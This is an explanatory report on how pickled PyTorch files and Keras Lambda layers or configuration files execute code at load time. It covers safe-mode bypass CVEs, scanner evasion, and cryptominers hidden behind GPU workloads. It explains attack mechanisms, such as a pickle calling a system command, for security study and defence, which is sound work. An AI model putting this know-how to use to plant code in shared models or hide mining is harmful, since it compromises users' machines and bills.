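# Machine-Learning Model Files That Run Code When Loaded, and Cryptomining on GPUs

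## Model files, code execution and GPU mining: the background

A model file is a machine-learning model saved to disk so that it can be loaded later or on another machine. Most of the file consists of the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model does its task well. Many model files also hold the model's structure (how many layers, of what type, in what order), and some hold program code. Files with code are risky because, if the software that opens one runs the code, whoever wrote the file has run a program on the user's machine. That program might steal passwords, or mine cryptocurrency on the machine's graphics processors and leave the owner to pay for the hardware and electricity.

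### What is in the file

PyTorch is an open-source library that many researchers use to build neural networks. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, a saved PyTorch file is a ZIP archive. It includes a folder of raw numbers and a file named data.pkl, which records what object the numbers belong to and how to rebuild it. This file uses pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. Unlike the raw numbers, a pickle file is a small program, which Python runs to rebuild the stored object. Turning a stored stream of bytes back into objects in memory is called deserialisation.

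PyTorch users can save the whole model object or just a "state dict", a table that pairs the name of each group of parameters with its values. PyTorch's developers recommend the state dict, citing compatibility rather than security. In an older edition of their note on saving models, they explain that a whole saved model depends on the exact classes and folders of the project it came from, and can break elsewhere.

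*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) draws two distinctions between model file formats. The first is between files that are enough to restore the model and files that hold only weights or settings and need the model's definition from somewhere else. The second is between formats that store code objects directly and formats that describe the model as data, for example in JSON, a plain-text format for structured information. The table below combines the two distinctions. Keras is a neural-network library, scikit-learn and XGBoost are libraries for other kinds of machine learning, ONNX is a format for moving models between libraries, and safetensors is a format built to hold only weights.

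| | Describes the model as data | Stores instructions for Python to run |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights only** | safetensors; Keras weights files | PyTorch state dicts, which are still pickles |
| **Whole model** | ONNX; XGBoost's JSON files; Keras archives without custom code | whole PyTorch models; pickled scikit-learn models; Keras archives with a stored Lambda function |

Keras appears in both columns because its archive is ordinary JSON unless the model's author adds a Lambda layer, which wraps a custom Python function. The JSON can then carry compiled Python code.

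Not everything in the left-hand column is completely safe. A file of pure weights is useless without a model definition, and Digregorio and colleagues point out that someone who copies that definition from an unverified source is still bringing in untrusted code. The safety of a data format also depends on the program that reads it. TensorFlow, the library underneath many Keras models, has a format called SavedModel that stores a graph of computations instead of pickled Python objects, but TensorFlow's developers still describe loading an untrusted SavedModel as insecure.

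### Why people load strangers' models

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so people start from one that somebody else has trained. *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse*, a 2026 paper on how scientists do this, describes three practices: conceptual reuse (reimplementing a published design), adaptation (training an existing model further for a new task) and deployment (converting a model to run in a new environment). Adaptation and deployment both start by loading the original author's model file, which someone reimplementing a design may never open.

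Publishers have their own reasons to give models away. The security company Trail of Bits noted in its March 2021 blog post *Never a dill moment* that a firm can release a trained model while keeping private the data and algorithms that produced it.

Most of this exchange goes through model hubs, sites where people publish and download models. The best known, Hugging Face, reported reaching 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026) puts the number of public model repositories there at 2.43 million in January 2026 and 2.96 million in August. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, as of March 2025. Repositories containing pickles were downloaded over 2.1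 billion times a month, though one busy server can account for many downloads.

Hubs vary a lot in how much they check models. Of the five that Digregorio and colleagues examined, only Hugging Face documented any scanning of uploads. PyTorch Hub fetches a repository from the code-hosting site GitHub and runs the loading code in it, rather than storing models itself.

### Remote code execution, and who the attacker is

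Remote code execution means that an outsider runs code of their choosing on someone else's machine. *Crypto Miner Attack* (Szabo and Hadad, 2025) defines it as exploiting a vulnerability to do this. In the textbook case, an attacker sends a malicious request to a server. With a model file, the attacker doesn't have to break in, because the victim downloads and loads the file, and the code runs inside the victim's own program. "Vulnerability" is a slightly odd word for this, since the pickle format is working as designed when it runs the code.

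The code runs with the victim's permissions. It can read any file the victim can read, use any passwords or cloud keys it can access, open network connections and start other programs, including ones that use the GPU. It can do much more damage from an administrator's account than from a restricted one. In Kellas and colleagues' summary, the malicious pickles that researchers have found on Hugging Face gathered details about the machine, stole credentials or opened a "reverse shell" (a connection that gives the attacker a command line), and mining is not among the examples.

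From here on, this report assumes the attacker described by Digregorio and colleagues. The attacker can create or alter a model file and distribute it on a public hub or directly by email or cloud storage. They have no prior access to the victim's machine and can't change its software, its settings or the options the victim picks when loading a model. The loading library is not malicious. Tampering with a model's weights so that it gives bad answers is a different attack, which needs no code to run at load time.

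An attacker with no access to a victim's machine can still distribute malicious code widely. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied its description almost word for word. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository reached the site's trending list and passed 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. The malicious code was in a script alongside the model, and users had to run that script themselves, so the case is evidence of how widely a stranger can distribute malicious code but not of the risks of model files themselves.

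### What a GPU does and what mining computes

An ordinary processor, or CPU, has a small number of fast cores that can each do different work, while a graphics processing unit, or GPU, has thousands of simpler cores that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, but GPUs also suit neural networks, because running one mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, which can be divided into many identical operations that run at the same time.

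A cryptocurrency keeps a public ledger of payments. In currencies that use mining, computers called miners compete to add the next block of payments to the ledger and collect a reward. They do this by repeatedly computing a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length number that looks random. Even the smallest change to the input gives a completely different result. A miner attaches an arbitrary number to the proposed block, computes the hash and checks whether the result falls below a target. If it doesn't, the miner changes the number and tries again. If the function has *N* equally likely outputs and *T* of them fall below the target, each try succeeds with probability *T/N*, and a miner needs *N/T* tries on average. There is no known shortcut, but each try is independent of the others, so a GPU can work on thousands of them in parallel.

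A single GPU might take years to find a winning hash, so miners join mining pools, which split the work among their members and share the rewards. Members prove their work by submitting hashes that meet a much easier target, and the pool pays them roughly in proportion to that work. Through a pool, someone who steals a little computing power can earn a small, steady income.

Criminals steal GPU time for mining because renting it would normally cost more than the mining earns. If a GPU computes *h* hashes an hour, each hash earns *r* on average, and the GPU costs *c* an hour to use, the hourly profit is *hr − c*. When mining is comfortably profitable, more miners join, the network raises the difficulty, and *r* falls, until mining barely pays for people with cheap electricity and hardware they already own. Someone renting from a cloud company also pays for the building, the staff and the company's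 margin, and bids against everyone who wants the same GPU for AI, so *c* is normally larger than *hr*. For a thief, *c* is close to zero, so any income is profit. As an invented example, if a GPU rents for $2 an hour and earns 10 cents an hour from mining, a renter who mines loses $1.90 an hour, while a thief makes 10 cents and the victim loses $2.

GPU mining has also become less profitable. Bitcoin miners moved to special-purpose chips long ago, and Ethereum, for years the main currency that people mined on GPUs, stopped using mining in September 2022. The drop in profit matters less to people who mine on someone else's machine without permission, which is called cryptojacking, because they don't pay the bills. Szabo and Hadad note that attackers have already done this with GPUs on hijacked cloud accounts.

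### How the two came together

Python's own developers were warning about pickle before 2011, the year to which writers on the subject often date the warnings. Python's *3.14.6 Security*, a page in the manual for Python 2.2, advised programmers never to unpickle a string of dubious origin, and described a check meant to stop pickles from calling functions not marked as safe. Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, wanted the check removed. In *new features for 2.3?*, a message to the developers' mailing list in January 2003, van Rossum (2003) wrote that unpickling data from an untrusted source was "insane" and that nothing could help with that. Python 2.3 replaced the safety checks with a plain warning. Van Rossum and Peters (2003) announced the removal later that January in *PEP 307*, explaining that nobody had done the audit needed to trust the checks and that they gave "a false sense of security".

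Publicity and working attacks followed in 2011. In March, the programmer Nelson Elhage, on the blog Made of Bugs (2011), analyzed a web server that unpickled a login token before checking the token's signature, so the check came too late. At the Black Hat security conference the same year, Slaviero (2011), in *Sour Pickles*, offered a full guide to exploiting what he called "a known flaw that moonlights as a powerful feature". He had met developers who didn't know about the problem and others who didn't believe anyone could alter their pickles.

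PyTorch came some years later and still used pickle. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.serialization* shows that pickle was already the default for saving in an early release. The choice was understandable at the time because pickle comes with Python and can handle almost any object. But its designers never meant it for files from strangers, and people in the field went on to share model files with strangers. When Trail of Bits raised this with PyTorch's maintainers in January 2021, the maintainers said they would consider more warnings and that users were responsible for making sure a model was trustworthy.

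Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. Its *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) described the danger of pickle as acceptable while the field was young but unacceptable once open sharing became central to it. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's standard loading function has by default blocked any function or class outside a short approved list. In February 2025, Szabo and Hadad connected the problem with pickle, and the similar one with Keras Lambda layers, to GPU mining by publishing a demonstration in which a short command hidden in the model downloads and starts a cryptocurrency miner.

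### What the evidence can settle

Two claims about this attack are disputed: that scanning a model file before loading it catches malicious code, and that a cryptominer can hide behind heavy GPU work. Szabo and Hadad argue that a miner can hide this way because a machine running AI models is expected to be busy and most security tools monitor the CPU.

A close reading of the format specifications and loading code can establish what a file is able to make a computer do, but not how often anyone does it. A published demonstration shows that someone can combine the necessary steps. Determining whether a monitor would detect the miner once it starts requires a separate experiment.

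Controlled tests come closest to answering the two disputed questions. To test a scanner, researchers run it on a set of malicious and harmless files, then measure the share of malicious files it misses (the false-negative rate) and the share of harmless files it flags (the false-positive rate). To test GPU telemetry, which is a graphics processor's readings of its own power, temperature, memory and utilisation, they run mining and machine learning on the same hardware and check whether the readings distinguish the two. The results depend on how representative the sample is, and an attacker who has read the published paper can try a method that wasn't tested.

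Measurements of model hubs can show how many suspicious files are in circulation, but they usually rely on scanners, which miss some malicious files and flag some harmless ones. Incident reports are the only direct evidence that criminals have mined on machines used for AI. The better reports explain how the attackers got in, which may or may not have been through a model file. Incident reports are a poor guide to how well miners hide, because they cover only the miners that someone noticed.

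## How loading a pickled model runs code

A pickle file contains a program for a simple imaginary computer, which Python simulates when it loads the file. Python's developers call this computer the pickle machine and describe it in the comments of pickletools, a module for inspecting pickles. Most of the machine's instructions build ordinary data such as numbers and lists, but a few import and call Python functions, so loading a model file can run a stranger's code.

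### The pickle machine

The machine keeps objects in two places, a stack and a memo. An opcode, which is one instruction in the file, can push an object onto the top of the stack, or pop objects off the top and push something made from them. The memo is a numbered store that lets the file reuse an object without describing it again. The machine executes each opcode once, in order. When it reaches the STOP opcode, it pops the object on top of the stack and returns it to the program loading the file.

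Pickle has no loops, conditions or arithmetic of its own, but some of its opcodes call ordinary Python code, which has loops and conditions and can also open files and network connections. This makes the format unsafe, even though, as Trail of Bits noted, its limited instructions might suggest otherwise.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risky opcodes into three groups: those that import something from Python, those that call it, and those that alter an existing object. The table below lists the main ones. A tuple is a fixed sequence of values, a class is a template from which Python makes objects, and a dictionary is a table of keys and values.

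| Group | Opcode | What it does to the stack |
|---|---|---|
| Import | GLOBAL | Reads a module's name and an object's name from the file, imports the object and pushes it |
| Import | STACK_GLOBAL | Pops the two names from the stack, imports the object and pushes it |
| Import | EXT1, EXT2, EXT4 | Reads a number from the file, looks up the name registered under it, imports that object and pushes it |
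| Invoke | REDUCE | Pops a tuple of arguments, calls the callable beneath it and puts the result in the callable's place |
| Invoke | NEWOBJ | Pops a tuple of arguments and a class, creates an object of that class and pushes it |
| Invoke | BUILD | Pops some saved state and applies it to the object beneath, using the object's own `__setstate__` method if it has one |
| Alter | APPEND | Pops a value and adds it to the list beneath |
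| Alter | SETITEM | Pops a value and a key and stores the pair in the dictionary beneath |

Other opcodes can also run code, partly because Python's developers never retire an opcode. They want old pickles to stay readable forever, so current loaders still accept INST, which dates from the original format and imports a class and constructs an object from it in one step.

Van Rossum and Peters introduced the EXT opcodes to save space, because programs that write many small pickles were repeating the same long class names in every one. With an EXT opcode, the file contains a short number instead of the name, and the loading program looks the number up in a registry in its own memory. Someone reading the file therefore can't tell what the opcode will import without knowing what the registry contains when the file is loaded. Qin and colleagues found that this causes problems for model scanners.

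APPEND and SETITEM are nearly always harmless, but the loader doesn't check that the object they modify is a list or dictionary that belongs to the model. An earlier opcode may have imported that object from the running program, in which case, as Qin and colleagues point out, the file changes the program's own state. A pickle can do this without using REDUCE.

### A worked example: rebuilding a date

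When Python pickles a date, the date class supplies a reference to the class and four bytes, two for the year and one each for the month and day (Storchaka, 2016, *Restored the __reduce__() methods of datetime objects*). The year needs two bytes because one byte can only hold a number from 0 to 255. For 20 July 1969, the four bytes are 7, 177, 7 and 20, since 1969 = 7 × 256 + 177.

Version 5 of the pickle format has been the default since Python 3.14, according to the module's manual page, *pickle*. In that version, the saved date takes up 43 bytes and contains 15 opcodes. Six are MEMOIZE, which copies the top object on the stack into the memo and leaves the stack unchanged. The table shows the other nine in order, with the top of the stack on the right.

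| Opcode | What it does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PROTO 5 | Gives the version of the format | empty |
| FRAME 32 | Gives the length of the block that follows, in bytes | empty |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE | Pushes the text "datetime" | "datetime" |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE | Pushes the text "date" | "datetime", "date" |
| STACK_GLOBAL | Pops both names, imports the class `date` from the module `datetime` and pushes it | the class `date` |
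| SHORT_BINBYTES | Pushes the four bytes | the class `date`, the bytes 7 177 7 20 |
| TUPLE1 | Wraps the top object in a tuple | the class `date`, a tuple holding the four bytes |
| REDUCE | Pops the tuple and calls `date` with its contents | the date 20 July 1969 |
| STOP | Pops the top object and returns it | empty |

The file contains the name of the date class and the data needed to make a date, not the date object itself. The object is created only when REDUCE calls the class. Programmers normally create a date by giving a year, a month and a day, so the class needs a special case for pickles. In a change to Python's date code hosted at remotebranch.eu, the class checks whether it has received a single four-byte value with a plausible month in the third byte, and if so, unpacks the bytes. A comment beside the test reads "Pickle support".

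### Why a system command works just as well

Python has two versions of the pickle machine, a fast one in C that it normally uses and a readable one in Python. Chromium hosts a copy of the readable version, in which the code for REDUCE is only a few lines long. That code pops the arguments, takes the callable beneath them, calls it without checking which callable it is, and stores the result.

The import step is no stricter. The loader imports the named module and fetches the named object from it. It also reports each import to Python's auditing system, so a monitoring program could watch for suspicious ones, but Python doesn't install such a monitor by default.

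A pickle with the same structure as the date pickle can run an operating system command. Its two names refer to a function that passes text to the operating system as a command, and its tuple holds the command's text instead of four bytes. STACK_GLOBAL still imports the named function, and REDUCE still calls it with the tuple's contents. Python's manual demonstrates this with a short handwritten pickle whose command prints "hello world". Loading it prints the words and returns 0, the operating system's code for success.

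The same generality makes pickle convenient. As Slaviero explained, pickle's virtual machine can create an object of any class that Python can find, without advance information about that class. PyTorch can therefore use pickle to save neural networks, even though pickle wasn't designed for them.

A loader can't block REDUCE entirely, because pickles of ordinary data use it. One of the sample pickles in the pickletools comments is a small list that includes the three-byte value `abc`. The two oldest versions of the format have no opcode for raw bytes, so the pickle stores the value as text, imports a conversion function and calls it with REDUCE. The date example uses REDUCE too. An attack differs from these examples in its choice of callable and arguments, so a safe loader has to decide which names to allow, as PyTorch's weights-only loader does with its list of approved names.

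Trail of Bits adds that importing can be dangerous even if nothing calls the imported object. Python runs a module's top-level code the first time a program imports it, so GLOBAL alone can run code. But GLOBAL is much less useful to an attacker than REDUCE, because an attacker who supplies only a model file can import only modules already on the victim's machine, and most modules do nothing harmful when imported.

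### What `__reduce__` does, and when

Descriptions of pickle attacks often mention a method named `__reduce__`. Python calls this method when someone saves an object, to get instructions for rebuilding it later, so the method doesn't run on the victim's machine. According to Kellas and colleagues, `__reduce__` returns a callable and some arguments, the saver writes both into the file, and the loader calls that callable with those arguments.

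A harmless example shows which code runs during saving and which runs during loading. Suppose a class has a `__reduce__` method that prints "saving" and then returns Python's `print` function with "loading" as its argument. Saving an object of this class displays "saving" and creates a file. Loading the file displays only "loading". The loader returns None, Python's empty value, because that is what `print` returns, and the original object is not rebuilt.

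Legitimate libraries use the method in the same way. A tensor is a table of numbers, such as a layer's weights. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a library whose tensor class returns a function that reads weights from disk and the name of the file to read. When someone loads the model, Python calls that function and gets the weights back.

The method can return up to six items, and the optional ones correspond to other opcodes in the table above. Saved state becomes a BUILD instruction, list items become APPEND instructions, and key-value pairs become SETITEM instructions. The sixth item is a function that applies the state instead of the usual mechanism, and the saver writes a REDUCE instruction to call it.

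Loading a pickled model runs some of a class's own methods. The NEWOBJ instruction calls `__new__`, which creates a blank object, and BUILD calls `__setstate__`, which fills it in. The ordinary setup method, `__init__`, usually doesn't run.

`__reduce__` runs when the file is created, so the victim's machine doesn't need the class that defined it, only the callable. Pickle stores functions by name, without their code, so the callable must already be installed on that machine. An attacker can still run new code, because Python comes with functions that execute any text they receive as Python code. The attacker names one of those functions and puts the new code in the arguments.

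An attacker doesn't need `__reduce__`, since anyone can write the opcodes directly. Checking a model's published source code for a suspicious `__reduce__` method is therefore a poor defence, because the source may be harmless while the model file contains instructions that the source could never have produced.

Almost all of the risk falls on the person who loads a pickle file, because whoever made the file controls the objects that pickle handles. Python's developers wrote in the Python 2.2 manual that they knew of no security problems with saving, since the programmer controls those objects.

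### Broken files and working models

The loader's main loop reads one byte, executes the matching opcode and moves on to the next byte, without first checking the whole file. If the last byte of the date pickle were meaningless instead of STOP, Python would construct the date and only then report an error. If the file called `print` instead of the date class, Python would print the text before reporting the error. Code in a model may therefore have run even if loading the model ends in an error.

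For the same reason, a program can't protect itself by inspecting the object that the loader returns. Peters (2001) opened a discussion on Python's bug tracker titled *Security review of pickle/marshal docs*. In it, Paul Rubin, a programmer who complained about pickle's safety in 2001, agreed that programs should check what they load, but warned that unpickling can do damage "before it even returns".

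Python has a command that displays a pickle's contents by loading the file and printing the result, so someone who uses it to inspect a suspicious pickle can run the code inside. For untrusted files, the Python manual recommends the pickletools command because it lists the opcodes without executing them.

A file with added code can also load without errors and produce a working model. Trail of Bits showed this using Fickling, its tool for analyzing and editing pickles. The company added a call that printed a greeting to a pickled list. When Python loaded the file, it printed the greeting and then returned the original list.

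A pickle can run an added call and still return the model because STOP returns only the object on top of the stack. A later opcode can discard the call's result, or the original instructions can build the model on top of it. According to the pickletools comments, the stack should be empty once STOP has taken the final object. The loader doesn't check this, but the pickletools disassembler, which lists the opcodes, reports an error if anything is left over.

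Trail of Bits did the same to a complete model based on PyTorch's official tutorial. Loading the altered model listed the files in the current directory and sent them to a remote server. The company also pointed out that added code could tamper with the model itself, and could be set to do so only on certain machines or at certain times of day. Getting good answers from a model in a test therefore isn't evidence that its file is free of malicious code.

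Python's manual suggests signing pickles so that the recipient can detect any change made after signing. This protects a user who trusts the model's author from someone else altering the file on the way. If the author is the attacker, the signature will be valid and the code will still run.

### Pickles inside other files

Most people who load a pickled model never see "pickle" in the file's name. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) lists several saving tools that use pickle's binary format, including PyTorch's save function, joblib (which many scikit-learn users save models with), and dill (which extends pickle to more kinds of object). Loading a file from any of them runs the pickle virtual machine.

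Libraries also put pickles inside archives. A PyTorch file is a ZIP archive containing a pickle named data.pkl. NeMo, NVIDIA's toolkit for speech and language models, uses TAR archives, an older way of bundling files. Some files from NumPy, the usual Python library for arrays of numbers, also need pickle to load. Qin and colleagues divide the loading of a model file that contains pickles into three stages: the library finds the pickle stream or streams in the file, the pickle machine executes them, and the resulting objects make up the model.

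PyTorch connects data.pkl to the separately stored weights through persistent IDs, which are pickle's labels for things outside the pickle. When the machine reaches one, it passes the label to a function that the loading library supplies and pushes the result onto its stack. PyTorch's function fetches the matching block of numbers from elsewhere in the archive. A model may be many gigabytes, but only the comparatively tiny data.pkl can run code.

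This packaging makes it hard to tell from the outside which files contain pickles. Qin and colleagues found 1,266 model files on Hugging Face whose extensions suggested they might contain pickles but which had no valid result from the site's own pickle scan. Of these, 685 (54%) needed pickle to load, 580 did not, and one was inaccessible. Scanners can also miss a pickle if they search an archive differently from the library that loads it.

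### The argument over the design

Python's developers have long regarded this as intended behaviour. In 2001, Peters opened a discussion on the bug tracker to pass on Rubin's complaint that the documentation didn't make the risks clear. The manual at the time suggested that because pickle didn't store code objects, people couldn't use it to smuggle Trojan horses into a program.

Rubin considered the behaviour a bug in the code and thought better documentation wasn't enough. Rubin also thought it was natural to want to load data from strangers, and programmers were already doing it. For example, Pyro, a library that let programs call each other over the internet, used pickle to carry the messages. Parts of Python's own module for web cookies also unpickled data from the visitor's browser. In both cases a malicious visitor could take over the server.

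Jeremy Hylton, one of Python's developers, replied that this was a request for a new feature. As far as Hylton could tell, these programs were using pickle to load untrusted files, which nobody had designed it to do securely. Rubin answered that, if so, the designer and the author of the manual had failed to communicate. A later copy of the thread, Python's *Security review of pickle/marshal docs* (2001), records that Barry Warsaw, another developer, rewrote the documentation and that any code changes had to wait for Python 2.3.

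Python 2.3 dropped the old safety checks instead. Van Rossum explained in January 2003 that he hadn't written pickle with safety in mind, and that it might have "conceptual holes", meaning problems that nobody could fix without redesigning it. He kept the feature that lets a program replace the import step with a stricter version, and restricted loaders still depend on it.

The manual still warns against unpickling untrusted data. It also acknowledges that importing anything a pickle names is unacceptable for many applications, and shows programmers how to restrict it. Leaving that restriction to programmers seems reasonable for people who use pickle to store their own data. They made the files, so they don't need protection from them, and a stricter loader would fail to load some of the objects they want to save.

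The argument that users should decide which files to trust is much less convincing for a format that people use to exchange models. Trail of Bits thought PyTorch's maintainers needed to do more than leave that decision to users. It argued that many people who work with models have no background in security, and that someone could add code to a legitimate model while its source code still looked harmless. Users may also never see the warning in Python's pickle manual, because they usually load a model by calling a function in PyTorch or another library, which then calls pickle out of sight.

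Even so, model publishers have been slow to give up pickle. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickled models in 9.3% of them. Kellas and colleagues reported 45%, but they also counted older repositories, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how fast the use of pickle is falling. The recent pickled models include some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and people download the most popular one 7.2 million times a month.

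## How Lambda layers and configuration files run code

A Keras file can run code even though it describes the model in JSON, which makes it look much safer than a pickle. The JSON can contain a compiled Python function or name a function for Keras to call. Models on Hugging Face can also include code in separate Python files, which the loading library finds through the model's configuration file.

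### What a Lambda layer is for

A Keras model consists of layers, each of which takes in numbers, transforms them and passes on the results. Keras comes with the common kinds of layer. An author who needs another kind can write a new layer class, but anyone who loads the model then needs a copy of that class. For a small step, such as dividing every pixel value in a photo by 255, it's easier to put a function in a Lambda layer, because Keras can save the function inside the model file.

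Python compiles functions into bytecode, a list of simple instructions for the Python interpreter. If the author writes an anonymous function (a "lambda" in Python), Keras converts its bytecode into text and writes it into the model's JSON, along with the function's default arguments and any outside variables it uses. The conversion uses marshal, a Python module that turns bytecode into a string of bytes and back. Oligo Security, a company that sells tools for detecting attacks on running software, pointed out that marshal treats code that runs a system command the same way as code that adds two numbers.

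A Lambda layer can carry a new function, whereas a pickle stores functions only by name. The function appears in the JSON as a long string of characters, which has to be decoded to learn what the function does. According to Corgea's *CVE-2026-12481 Keras Lambda safe mode deserialization RCE*, Keras's manual calls this way of saving layers "potentially unsafe". The published demonstration of a cryptominer in a model file used a Lambda layer.

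### When the function runs

Keras handles the stored function at three different moments, and the author's code doesn't run at all of them.

| Moment | What Keras does | Does the author's code run? |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the function | Turns the stored bytecode back into a Python function | No |
| Reconstructing the model | Calls each layer to reconnect it to the others | Usually, before the user gets the model |
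| Prediction | Calls each layer on real data | Yes |

Marshal has no equivalent of pickle's REDUCE opcode, so it recreates a function without calling it, although Oligo Security describes marshal as executing code when it loads, like pickle. Python's developers still warn against using marshal on untrusted data, since malformed bytes can crash the interpreter or worse.

Keras first calls the layers of many models while loading them. Layers can be connected in branching arrangements, and the JSON records the connections. To restore them, Keras creates each layer and calls it on the outputs of the layers before it, normally using placeholders that have a shape but no values. *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* (2025), by the software security company JFrog, traces this process and shows that calling a Lambda layer calls the function inside it.

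If the function prints "hello" and returns its input unchanged, nothing prints when Keras rebuilds the function. "hello" prints when Keras reconnects the layers, which happens during loading, so a user who loads the model only to look at its structure still runs the code. The first prediction prints "hello" again. Later predictions may not, because Keras on TensorFlow usually calls the Python function once to record its mathematical operations (known as tracing) and then reuses the recording.

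### Safe mode and the files it didn't cover

Keras 2.13 introduced safe mode, which is on by default. Before rebuilding a function, Keras checks whether the JSON entry contains stored Lambda code and stops with an error if it does. Since Keras never rebuilds the function, it can't call it later either. But someone with a legitimate Lambda layer may have to turn safe mode off, which also allows any other stored code in the file.

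In April 2024 the CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that helps researchers and companies disclose software flaws, warned about older versions, which many users were still running. Its *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) describes how an attacker could add code to a popular model and redistribute it. The flaw is listed as CVE-2024-3660 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Google, which develops TensorFlow, didn't consider it a vulnerability because TensorFlow's documentation already covered the risk. The center published the CVE anyway to give users a clear reason to upgrade.

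Upgrading Keras didn't fully solve the problem, because safe mode applied only to the newer .keras format. Keras could still load models in the older HDF5 format, whose files usually end in .h5. Oligo Security made an H5 file with a Lambda layer that printed a message, and the message appeared when the company loaded the file in what was then the newest version of Keras. An attacker could therefore avoid safe mode by using the older format, whichever version of Keras the victim had.

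Other programs that used Keras to open H5 files had the same problem. Oligo Security's test file also ran its code in TFLite Converter, Google's tool for preparing models for phones, and in Apache Beam, a data-processing system. Neither program had a CVE for this problem, so a company that checked its software only against lists of known vulnerabilities would have missed it.

Digregorio and colleagues later found that users who explicitly asked for safe mode when loading an H5 file got no protection and no warning. Keras accepted the setting but never passed it to the code that handled the old format. Google's security team declined to treat this as a bug to fix, telling the researchers that safe mode wasn't reliable enough to be a security boundary and was perhaps poorly named. But the Keras developers fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-9905, in version 3.11.3.

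Since that release, safe mode has applied to Lambda layers in both formats. Keras has also tightened its other checks on old files. NewReleases' *github keras-team/keras v3.12.2* lists a ban on H5 files that link to external data. But Keras' manual page, *Whole model saving & loading*, still describes safe mode as applying only to the newer format.

### Why a list of names can be as dangerous as bytecode

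Even if stored bytecode is blocked, a Lambda layer can still run code by referring to an existing function by its module and name, with arguments supplied in the JSON. Keras imports the function while loading the model, then calls it when it reconnects the layers, so loading the model can run code even though reading JSON alone does not. This is in effect the same combination of import and call that makes pickle dangerous.

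Safe mode did not originally prevent this, because it checked only for stored Lambda code. JFrog found that a model could make Keras call almost any function installed on the victim's machine, as long as the first argument was a tensor and the others were passed by name. These restrictions ruled out many functions, but JFrog still found one in Python's standard library that would run a system command.

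Keras 3.9, released in March 2025, restricted these imports to Keras and a few related packages. JFrog considered this only a partial fix because Keras itself contains functions that an attacker can misuse. For example, a malicious model could use Keras's file-download function to put a file of the attacker's choice almost anywhere on the victim's disk.

Digregorio and colleagues conclude from cases like this that the more kinds of model a format can describe, the more an attacker can do with it, whether the format uses JSON or pickle. They based this on a comparison of 13 ways to save and load models in five widely used frameworks: Keras, TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost. They classed seven of these methods as having some security-oriented design and six as having none.

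Three of the seven formats save only weights. XGBoost's JSON files can be more complete because XGBoost models all have much the same structure, and the library already contains the code for that structure. ONNX allows only a limited set of operations, which is why scikit-learn's documentation calls it the most secure of its options, but many scikit-learn models can't be converted to it.

The other two, Keras with safe mode and the Skops library, are designed to restore a much wider range of whole models and are still presented as secure. Hugging Face introduced Skops in 2022 as a safer way to save scikit-learn models. Skops describes the model in JSON and shows the user any types outside its trusted list, which the user must approve before the model will load.

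### Six flaws in Keras and Skops

Digregorio and colleagues manually reviewed the code of both libraries and found six previously unknown flaws. Each one let a malicious file run any code the attacker chose.

| Library | CVE | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | CVE-2025-1550 | The loader accepted functions from outside Keras as layers | An allowlist of modules, in version 3.9 |
| Keras | CVE-2025-9906 | A model could use Keras's own functions to turn safe mode off while loading | Tighter rules on what a model can name, and a denylist of some Keras utilities |
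| Keras | CVE-2025-9905 | The loader ignored safe mode for H5 files | Safe mode for H5 files, in version 3.11.3 |
| Skops | CVE-2025-54413 | The user approved one name, but the loader could fetch something else through it | Checks on the actual object, and a fuller list for the user, in version 0.12.0 |
| Skops | CVE-2025-54412 | The loader checked a full name but used only part of it | A requirement that the full name match, in version 0.12.0 |
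| Skops | CVE-2025-54886 | A tool for writing model descriptions switched to joblib, which uses pickle, if the file wasn't a ZIP archive | Explicit permission from the user, in version 0.13.0 |

The first flaw worked without a Lambda layer. Keras expected the JSON to name a layer, but it also accepted the name of an ordinary Python function without further checks. The second flaw bypassed the fix for the first, which limited imports to trusted modules, mostly Keras's own. The researchers found a function inside Keras that changed the safe mode setting. Their test model called that function to turn safe mode off, then loaded more content. JFrog had independently reported the related problem with downloading files, which is tracked separately as CVE-2025-8747.

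The researchers could get a harmless-looking type, such as Python's integer, onto the list that Skops asked the user to approve, then use the approved entry to reach functions that run code. Even a careful user would have had little reason to refuse the type. The last Skops flaw was simpler. Skops chose how to read a file based on its contents, so it passed a pickle with the .skops extension to joblib without a warning.

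Before this study, nobody had assigned a CVE to the .keras format or to safe mode, and Skops had only one, but so few CVEs were poor evidence of safety. In January 2025, Keras's developers fixed a flaw that let the library unpickle untrusted data from a weights file, without publishing a security advisory. Someone had apparently reported the problem almost a year earlier to a bug bounty site, which pays people for finding flaws, and the site seems to have rejected the report.

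Fixes also take time to reach users. Digregorio and colleagues counted Keras downloads in the three weeks after version 3.9.0 came out. That version was downloaded most, followed by 2.15.0 (1.1 million downloads) and 2.13.1 (900,000), both from 2023. Automated systems account for many downloads, so these figures don't count people, but many machines were still installing old versions.

More flaws have appeared in 2026. One involved programs that rebuild a single Lambda layer or copy a model without using the normal loading command. OSV's *CVE-2026-12481* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, explains that safe mode could then be left unset. Keras treated the unset value as "off" and rebuilt the stored bytecode. Checkmarx's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data* lists the affected versions as 3.x before 3.15.0.

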